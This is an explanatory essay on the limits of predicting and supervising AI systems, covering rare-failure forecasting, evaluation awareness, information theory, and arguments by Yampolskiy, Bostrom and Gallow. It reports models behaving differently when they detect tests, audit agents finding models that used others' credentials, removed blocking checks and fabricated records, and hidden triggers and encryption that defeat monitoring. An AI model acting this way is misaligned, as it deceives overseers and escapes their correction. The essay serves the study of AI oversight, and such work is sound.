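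If people use the AI 10 million times, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 runs can't show that. The engineer would need about 30 million runs without a failure to bring the bound down to one expected failure in 10 million uses.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Engineers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close the system came to failing. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request often has a small chance of complying if someone asks again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each request in a sample, then used the highest values to forecast the worst case in a much larger set of requests.

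Let p(n) be the chance of compliance that only one request in n exceeds. Roughly, it is the chance for the worst of n requests. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, Jones and colleagues assumed that for large n

−log p(n) = A / n^k.

They estimated the constants A and k from the ten highest values in the sample. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^8 chance of success, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. Multiplying the number of requests by ten has halved the exponent from 8 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase halves it again, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The engineer can therefore get a warning from a test in which the model refused every request.

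To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to produce particular harmful text. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample was too low 72 per cent of the time.

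They also asked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and forecast the highest chance of a misaligned answer. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 when no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect how it acts in less artificial situations.

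Many small risks can also add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

The method assumes that future requests will come from the same source as the sample, but people who want to misuse a model change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three powers of ten, but going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would take six. The method would probably fail completely on a model with a hidden ten-token trigger, because a sample without the trigger might contain no sign that it exists.

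### When the system recognises a test

An exact copy given exactly the same inputs as the original can't behave differently just because it is in a test. But test inputs usually differ from real ones, because someone has to invent the emails, files and tool responses. A capable model may detect the difference. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make a test misleading even if the engineer runs it millions of times.

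Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in automated audits that put its models in a wide range of test situations. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tested model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. These figures depend on the scoring model's judgement.

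Other developers' models show the same trend. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports its safety tests, states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

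A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has detected that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes an earlier case in which Anthropic's measure of verbalized awareness improved from one model to the next, but other evidence suggested that the newer model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

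Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published on 3 November 2026. They tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with those from similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

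The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

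An informal experiment found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate of shortcuts from 34 to 7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. A tester who included that line would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut without it. peralice calls the results very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days.

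An engineer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse or always better than test behaviour. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness appeared to have modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of the effect's size or direction.

The worst case for the engineer is an AI that does harm only when it believes a situation is real, because then only the tests that fool it count. If 20 per cent of her 3,000 tests fool it, she has 600 useful runs, and the upper bound on its rate of harm in situations it believes are real rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If 1 per cent fool it, she has 30 useful runs and the bound is about 10 per cent. She may not know which tests fooled it, and a superintelligence might recognise every test and behave well in all of them.

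More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model can recognize even a test built from real conversations if the simulated tool responses contain inconsistencies. OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors to search for situations that make a model misbehave. These auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), such audits don't show how often these problems occur in real use, so OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use. Monitoring real work requires no invented inputs, but it may reveal a failure only after the harm is done, unless a person or program must approve each risky action first.

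## What limits does Shannon's information theory set?

An engineer who monitors an AI sees only part of what determines its next action. Shannon's information theory limits how well anyone can predict from incomplete evidence, however intelligent they are and however fast their computers. These limits don't apply to a predictor who has all the facts, no matter how long the calculation would take.

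### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Suppose that each morning the AI at the dam keeps the floodgates shut with a probability of 1/2, opens them slightly with a probability of 1/4, and opens them halfway or fully with a probability of 1/8 each. An engineer could find out today's choice by asking "Are they shut?", then "Are they slightly open?", then "Are they halfway open?", and stopping at the first yes. She needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three a quarter of the time, which makes 1.75 on average. This is the entropy of the AI's choice:

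H = −Σ p log₂ p = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Suppose a warning light comes on whenever the AI is about to open the gates. If the light is off, the gates will stay shut and no uncertainty remains. If it is on, the three remaining options have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The light is on half the time, so the average uncertainty after looking at it, called the conditional entropy, is 0.75 bits. The mutual information between the light and the AI's choice is the amount by which the light reduces the uncertainty, 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

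The capacity of a channel is the most mutual information it can carry per use. A working light with two states has a capacity of 1 bit. If the light randomly shows the wrong state 11 per cent of the time, its capacity falls to about half a bit, so sending a long message reliably takes about two signals for every bit of the message.

### What evidence can and cannot do

The data-processing inequality limits what anyone can extract from evidence. Let W be the AI's plan, X the engineer's evidence about it, and Y anything that someone computes from X without further evidence about W. Then

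I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X),

where I is mutual information. If the engineer's logs contain 4 bits of information about the plan, she can give them to a superintelligence to analyse, but its report will contain at most 4 bits about the plan too, unless it also draws on something else it knows.

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. If there are M equally likely possibilities and the evidence provides I bits about which is correct, then

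chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 equally likely plans, log₂ M is 10. An observer with 4 bits of evidence therefore guesses wrong at least half the time, since 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 1/2.

The engineer can come very close to that limit. An informant who names the correct plan half the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, provides almost exactly 4 bits. If she always believes him, she is right half the time. A document that reveals only which of 16 equal groups the plan belongs to also provides 4 bits, but it leaves her with 64 equally likely plans, so her best guess is right one time in 64. The inequality gives the best result 4 bits could achieve, and many kinds of evidence do much worse.

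The assumption that all the plans are equally likely also matters. If the AI chooses the same plan on 99 days out of 100, the engineer can be right 99 per cent of the time without any evidence about today.

### When the predictor already has the facts

If the engineer has the AI's code, all its inputs and its random seed, the conditional entropy of its output is zero, so Fano's inequality no longer implies any errors. Shannon's theory doesn't measure how hard it is to calculate that output.

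Encrypted messages show the difference between having information and being able to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. They have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an ordinary analyst learns almost nothing from them. A one-time pad combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit that the sender never uses again, and the result has no mutual information with the message's contents. A superintelligence might break an ordinary cipher, but without the key it could learn only the length of a message encrypted with a one-time pad.

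An AI could use the same techniques to make its choices hard to predict. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. If the seed has 256 bits, a million bits of output have an entropy of at most 256 bits, and anyone with the seed can reproduce the output. But if the generator is secure, predicting the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss without the seed would take an infeasible amount of computing power. Most cryptographers believe that secure generators exist, though no one has proved it.

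### Information that a particular observer can use

Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the observer's abilities into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that she is able to use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible results, and it scores −log₂ p when it gave probability p to the result that occurred. A method that gave the result a probability of 1/8 therefore scores 3 bits, and lower scores are better. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average score that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y without evidence, and H_V(Y | X) for the lowest with evidence X. The usable information is the improvement:

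I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this is the same as Shannon's mutual information.

For example, suppose the AI opens the gates when exactly one of two sensors is on, and each sensor is independently on half the time. The two readings together determine what the AI will do, so they contain 1 bit of Shannon information about its action. An observer who can use only one reading gets no usable information, since either sensor alone leaves the chances at 50-50. Adding a lamp that comes on when the readings differ would give the same observer the full bit.

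Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data-processing inequality, because computation can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) rejects this description, arguing that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is more accurate, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's measure, and making information easier to use does not violate it. Either way, processing can be very valuable to a supervisor. An engineer who has a model's weights already has all the information in them, but she may learn far more with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into a form she can read.

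Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon information. Xu and colleagues proved that an estimate from a sample of data is likely to be close to the true value if the methods in V are not too complex. Halving the bound on the error typically takes four times as much data. But an estimate applies only to the methods in V, so even if it is low, somebody with better methods might still predict the AI well.

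### Epiplexity

An observer with limited computing power may find part of an AI's behaviour random and another part complicated but learnable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate these parts. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(X)).

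The length of the chosen program, in bits, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures the regularities that an observer with this time limit would find worth learning. The remaining term, the time-bounded entropy, measures how unpredictable the data remain to her after she has learned them.

To illustrate, they trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. The starting row determines the final row, so Shannon's conditional entropy is zero for every rule. The models quickly learned rule 15, whose behaviour is repetitive. They made no progress on rule 30, which therefore had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They improved slowly on rule 54, which indicated both randomness and a lot of learnable structure.

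These results depend heavily on the observer. Anyone who knows rule 30 can find the final row with a short program that makes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. So the experiment shows that these models did not learn to predict rule 30 with the computing power they had, not that rule 30 is unpredictable after 48 steps.

The direction of a prediction can matter too. Finzi and colleagues found that a model could learn to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 from the starting row as well as Shannon's theory allows, but could not learn to predict the starting row from the result that well. Inferring an AI's secret instructions from its actions also means working backward, and may be much harder than predicting the actions from the instructions.

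Finzi and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and became superhuman at the game by playing against itself. The rules and the training program are short, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet its weights store megabytes of information about how to play well. An engineer could therefore understand every line of an AI's training code and still know almost nothing about the AI it produces.

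### Steering also takes information

Information theory also limits how well a supervisor can steer a system. Under the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, a controller needs enough different responses to cope with the different disturbances it faces.

Consider a dial with 1,024 equally likely positions. A controller can see the dial perfectly and wants to turn it to zero, but has only 16 buttons, each of which turns it by a different fixed amount. No button can bring two different positions to the same place. Each final position can therefore come from at most 16 starting positions, so at least 1,024/16 = 64 final positions remain possible. In bits,

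remaining uncertainty ≥ 10 − log₂ 16 = 6.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied controllers that have a limited view of the system. The idea of using information to reduce a system's entropy is older, and *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* traces it to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a tiny demon that sorts the molecules of a gas by observing them. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives Touchette and Lloyd's result for a single action:

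ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is how much a controller that observes the system can reduce the system's entropy, ΔH_open is the most any controller could reduce it without observing the system, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller.

Suppose the controller can now turn the dial by any amount, but its sensor shows only which of 16 equal sectors the dial is in. If the controller ignores the sensor, turning the dial leaves every position equally likely, so ΔH_open is zero. The sensor provides 4 bits, which let the controller bring the dial into the sector that starts at zero. This leaves 64 possible positions, or 6 bits of uncertainty, the minimum the bound allows. If a finer sensor then provides 4 more bits, the controller can reduce the possibilities to four, and another 2 bits are enough to remove the remaining uncertainty.

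A spring that returns the dial to zero from any position removes all 10 bits at once, without the controller having to look at the dial. This doesn't violate either result, because ΔH_open is now 10 bits and Ashby's argument no longer applies when a single action brings every position to the same place. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) states Touchette and Lloyd's bound as the mutual information alone, but that is correct only when acting blindly cannot reduce the entropy.

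An off switch is like the spring if it works regardless of what the AI is doing. A supervisor may then be able to stop a system that has far more possible plans than she has responses. We can't infer from either result whether a superintelligence would leave the switch working. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a dial that is certain to stop at the wrong position has zero entropy.

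### One property needs far fewer bits

If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each chosen independently from 1,024 equally likely options, a complete record of the run contains 10,000 bits. Whether the agent opened the floodgates is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most 1 bit. If the agent opens them in one run in a thousand, the entropy of the answer is about 0.011 bits.

That tiny figure is an average and can mislead. A supervisor who always answers "no" is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but she misses every run in which the gates open. She needs to know about those rare runs, and entropy doesn't measure how much damage each mistake would do.

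She also needs the bit that answers her question. Suppose a run is harmful if the agent uses a certain tool an odd number of times, and the agent is equally likely to use it or not at each step. Someone who sees 999 of the 1,000 steps has no information about whether the run is harmful, because the missing step is equally likely to make the total odd or even. By contrast, a sensor on the floodgates shows whether they have opened, even if the engineer knows nothing about the agent's other actions. Engineers can make supervision much easier by designing a system so that the property they care about shows up in a few places they can watch.

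### Human feedback as a limited channel

Developers often train language models by asking people to rate or compare the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the person giving feedback as a channel with two stages. The person forms a private judgement based on what they want, then expresses that judgement as feedback. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can carry no more information about what the person wants than the stage with the lower capacity can transmit.

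Cao then applies Fano's inequality. In the simplest case, the person has one of M equally likely aims, each aim has a single correct answer, and the feedback carries at most C bits. The model's chance of error is then at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. For a 1 per cent chance of error with 1,024 possible aims, the feedback must carry at least 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 bits. With about a million aims, it must carry at least 18.8 bits.

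Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot by itself overcome this limit. That is true in the model, where each label concerns a new aim and gives no information about the others. But if a person keeps the same aim and answers three questions about it, each answer might provide 4 new bits, and the total of 12 bits would be enough to identify one aim out of 1,024. More questions won't help if the person can never tell two plans apart, because they will give the same feedback about both.

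The calculation also assumes that the context reveals nothing about which aim is correct. Language models learn a lot about what people want from the text they train on, so the feedback has fewer aims to distinguish. Cao doesn't measure the capacity of any real feedback process and leaves this for future work. The limit is therefore conditional, and it falls as the capacity rises.

Cao suggests that once a model has learned everything useful from human feedback, further training teaches it the quirks of the people who gave the feedback. This might help explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. The explanation is plausible, but the argument for it is theoretical.

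*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) examines the case where an AI notices distinctions that a person misses. Suppose the AI recognises four kinds of emergency at the dam that all look the same to the operator. If it can send him only one bit, at least two kinds must share a message, and he may respond to one of them wrongly. Two bits are enough to tell all four apart.

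Nixon represents both parties as simple controllers with a fixed number of memory states. Each groups together the histories that it can't distinguish. If the sender distinguishes A groups and the receiver distinguishes B, the critical rate is

log₂ A − log₂ B bits per step.

In one simulated environment, a controller with 16 memory states distinguished 781 groups of histories and a controller with one state distinguished 289, so the critical rate was about 1.43 bits per step. Nixon calls it "structurally impossible" to preserve the sender's intent below that rate. The impossibility disappears at higher rates, and a message long enough to identify any of the sender's groups removes the mismatch completely.

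The critical rate was a poor guide to how much communication the agents needed. Below that rate, the receiver must confuse some situations, but the average error may be small if those situations are rare. When Nixon allowed for how often each situation arose, the estimated requirement fell from 1.43 bits to 0.29 for a controller that acted at random, and to 0.08 for controllers that acted nearly optimally. But when he required much closer agreement, the code he tested needed 10 bits per step, enough to give each of the 781 groups its own message.

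The theory assumes that both parties observe the same history, and some of its results also require that the receiver's actions don't affect what the sender sees. Nixon tested it on small simulated environments, the largest of which had 257 states. No one knows how many groups a person or a language model distinguishes, so he can't calculate a critical rate for any real pair. He also assumes that each human comparison in RLHF provides 1 to 2 bits. Another problem with applying the theorem to RLHF is that the theorem has the AI sending messages to the person, while in RLHF the person sends judgements to the AI.

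Nixon recognises that the critical rate may be too high because it counts every distinction the AI makes. If two kinds of emergency require the same response, the operator doesn't need to tell them apart.

### How much can a supervisor take in and send?

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that a person takes in about a billion bits a second through the senses but conveys only about 10 through behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. For example, a fast typist might type ten characters a second. English text contains roughly one bit per character, because each letter is fairly easy to guess from those before it, so she conveys about 10 bits a second. How hard she presses the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

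*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and reports higher estimates for particular activities, such as 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and about 35 for speech. The estimate depends partly on what counts as output. For example, the typist constantly makes small adjustments to keep her balance and position her hands, and none of these appear in the text.

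The disagreement often makes little difference for supervising AI. Suppose 100 agents each produce 100 tokens a second, with an average entropy of 2 bits per token, for a total of 20,000 bits a second. A supervisor who can convey 10 bits a second is 2,000 times too slow to choose every token, and one who can convey 50 is still 400 times too slow.

Approving or rejecting an action takes only one bit, but the supervisor first has to understand the action. A 1,000-word report contains about 6,000 bits, which would take her two to four minutes to read at 28 to 45 bits a second. An AI could write her a shorter summary, but it might leave out a fact that would have changed her mind.

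She can save time by setting rules in advance. The rule "Never open the gates more than halfway without my approval" contains about 60 bits, and she could type it in six seconds. If the gate controls enforce the rule, it applies to everything the agents do afterwards, however many tokens they produce.

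## Must a predictor be as intelligent as the agent it predicts?

An AI may be hard to predict simply because it is more intelligent than the person predicting it. Vinge's principle is based on this idea. The usual argument for the principle is that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue. Yampolskiy turned that argument into a proof about superintelligence.

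### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

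The weakest part of Yampolskiy's proof is the claim that making the same decisions requires the same intelligence. Suppose a chess novice's laptop runs an exact copy of her opponent's engine, which has no random element and a fixed search depth. She can predict every move and play as well as the engine by copying it, but she is still a novice without the laptop. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by covering only predictions made "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof has no such limit, and adding one would make it irrelevant to most engineers, because they use computers.

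She could also work through the engine's calculations on paper, but not in time to be useful. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Someone who took a minute over each position would need about 68,000 years to predict one move.

The proof also concerns only a person who predicts every decision, as Yampolskiy's subtitle for the published version shows, *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. Someone who can't predict all of an agent's actions might still predict nearly all of them. In chess, for example, a player in check may have only one legal move, which almost anyone can predict.

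A chess player can be good at predicting an engine's moves and still play much worse than it does. Suppose a club player correctly predicts 90 per cent of the engine's moves, and her errors are independent. Her chance of predicting every engine move in a 40-move game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. If she played the moves she predicted, she would choose a different move from the engine about four times a game, and one bad move can be enough to lose.

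Where people already know the best move, as in noughts and crosses, they can predict a superintelligence without being its equal in anything else.

These examples are consistent with Yampolskiy's concession that statistical prediction can beat chance. But he also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent's capacity to surprise us is proportional to how much more intelligent it is than we are. This can't be right in general, because a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would not surprise us at all.

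The proof doesn't support his further conclusion that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. If the AI at the dam has no connection to the floodgates and no way of getting one, the engineer doesn't have to predict what it will do to know that it won't open them.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is equal to

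193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

He reportedly said that finding these factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Checking them takes one long multiplication. Someone who asks a superintelligence to factor a much larger number can't predict the answer, but she knows that a correct one will pass this check. She can reject a wrong answer without being able to find the factors herself.

Unfortunately, many plans can't be checked before they are carried out. Yampolskiy quotes a definition of "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an agent uses facts we don't know to devise strategies that we couldn't recognise in advance as successful. A tenth-century physician who read instructions for making penicillin could not have told from the text that the drug would work. He could have found out by giving it to patients, but if the instructions had been for a slow poison, he would have learned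 this only after poisoning them.

### Does a worse model of the world mean worse predictions?

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* contains a later version of Yampolskiy's proof. The proof starts from the claim that more intelligent agents have better models of their environment. An agent's actions depend on its model, so we would have to reproduce the model to predict the actions. A less intelligent predictor has a worse model, so it can't reproduce the agent's.

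A predictor may not need to be as intelligent as the agent it predicts, because a given choice may depend on only a small part of the agent's model of the world. A physicist has a far better model of the world than her ten-year-old son, but he may know which pizza she will order. He has a good model of her, and most of what she knows doesn't affect the order.

The paper considers whether a less intelligent predictor could compensate by being faster. It calls this implausible in practice, because the pressures that make agents intelligent also tend to make them fast, and because neural networks already run much faster than human thought. But an engineer can make her predictions with a computer, including one that runs a copy of the AI, so she isn't limited to the speed of her own thoughts.

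The argument does give a good reason to expect that people who rely on their own understanding will predict AIs' choices less well as AIs base more of those choices on facts and inferences that people lack.

### Why results can be easier to predict than actions

In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines visiting an unfamiliar city where a friend drives him to the airport. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. If the route has 12 junctions with three possible exits each, there are 531,441 possible sequences of turns, and the friend picks one of the few that end at the airport. If a road is closed, the friend takes another route, so a change of route needn't change the destination.

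This kind of prediction differs from the coarse-graining of cellular automata, where each summary of the system lets us calculate the next. The passenger can predict where the car will stop, but not even roughly where it will be in ten minutes.

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue, to show that a forecast of the result can contain information that forecasts of the moves lack. When you play Deep Blue, you assign a probability to every legal move before each of its turns. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign for Deep Blue in the same position. Your forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well expect to beat RandomBlue.

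Suppose you give Deep Blue a 2 per cent chance of giving up its queen in a certain kind of position, and it does so in one such position out of 50. Your estimate is perfectly calibrated, but Deep Blue gives up its queen in the positions where the sacrifice works, and you can't tell which those are. RandomBlue also gives up its queen one time in 50, but regardless of whether the sacrifice works, so it usually loses the queen for nothing.

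An unexpected move should therefore change your expectations in opposite directions, depending on which program makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue does, it has probably picked a bad move at random, and your chances have improved.

Chess ratings provide numerical forecasts of this kind. Under the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is d points higher than her opponent's has an expected score of

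E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score is 76 per cent for a lead of 200 points, 91 per cent for 400 and 99 per cent for 800. Anyone can use the formula without knowing how the pieces move.

However, the ratings come from past games and apply to games played under the usual rules. An amateur can beat a top engine that has to start without its queen. *Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. This is 58 per cent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of only about 58 rating points, and six games are too few to establish even that. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 the year before. Its programmers were right both times that it would steer towards a win, but they couldn't tell from this whether it would succeed.

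### A known goal, a known domain and enough competence

Yudkowsky's confidence that he will reach the airport depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. A passenger in a stranger's car couldn't be sure of any of this.

For an AI, the goal may be the hardest of these to know. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that appealing to an AI's goals doesn't avoid the problem of predicting it. If an AI's goal is only a summary of what it tends to do, we have to predict its behaviour before we can know the goal. If training produces the goal, we may be wrong about what the AI has learned. In their example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze has instead learned to prefer red floors, and once it has access to red paint, it starts painting the ground. They grant that a goal written directly into the system would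 solve the problem, but the most capable AI systems don't have one.

The objection that appealing to goals is circular goes too far, because past behaviour can be evidence of a goal that also explains future behaviour. Yudkowsky presumably trusts his friend for that reason. But the inference is less reliable when the future differs from the past, as it did for the robot once it had paint, or when the AI has behaved differently because it recognised a test.

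The predictor also needs to know roughly what the agent can affect. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An agent with a web browser and a bank account has no such clear boundary. Some limits still apply, and Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. He also quotes the counterargument that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, though both had the same kind of brain.

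A system can be superhuman overall and still have weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that the engine Stockfish wrongly rates as winning because it has more pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, does no better on them. Yet both engines beat every human player. We can safely predict that Stockfish will beat a grandmaster, but we would be wrong to predict that it will find the right move in every position.

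### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom still suggests three ways to predict such an agent, even if we can't follow its thinking.

One way to predict an agent more intelligent than we are is through its design. If programmers succeed in giving the agent a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and greater intelligence will make it more resourceful in doing so. Developers can't yet control an agent's goals well enough to do this.

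We might also predict a superintelligence from motives it inherited. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it might keep some of that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Language models may pick up some human habits by learning from human writing, but this is much weaker evidence about their motives than a copied brain would provide.

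The third doesn't require us to know the agent's final goal. Under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some things are useful for such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources after it has made them, so that it can keep recounting them. Each recount is less useful than the last, but if the agent wants nothing else and loses nothing by recounting, it has no reason to stop.

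If Bostrom is right, intelligence makes this kind of prediction easier, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. The thesis also lets us infer some of an agent's aims from what it has built. In Arbital's example of an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that an intelligent designer wanted to move energy efficiently, even if we had no idea what the energy was for.

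Bostrom lists many exceptions. An agent that can consult a reliable expert may not need more knowledge of its own, and one that wants others to trust it may deliberately change its goals. He also cautions that convergence doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a superintelligence could pursue the expected aims in ways that wouldn't occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

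### What would an AI with random desires do?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that instrumental convergence supports many predictions. Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. To predict whether a superintelligence will pursue something useful, we also need to know what it would have to give up and what its alternatives are, and these depend on what it wants.

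Gallow then calculates what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He assumes that we expect it to value every possible outcome equally, that it is as likely to value each outcome more than we expect as less, and that learning how much it values one outcome gives us no information about how much it values the others. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are.

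Small biases appear when there are more options. An act whose result is certain is somewhat more likely to be the agent's favourite than a gamble, because a gamble's value is an average over several results, and averages are less often extreme. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of choosing three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent, and the most certain act has the highest chance.

The agent also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others available on later days. If its valuations of the ten prizes all come from the same distribution and nothing else matters to it, today's prize has a 1 in 10 chance of being its favourite, so it will wait nine times out of ten.

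But a choice that can lead to more options later may also risk the agent's life. Gallow imagines an agent that can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to choose safety.

Gallow finds better support for Bostrom's claim that agents will keep their goals. Suppose an agent can either choose freely between a and b tomorrow or change its desires today so that it will choose a. If the values it assigns to the three possible results are independent and identically distributed, changing its desires is best only one time in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes Bostrom's claim, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has. That may be true after the change, but beforehand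 the agent can still compare the two futures by its present desires, and Gallow's calculation is about that choice.

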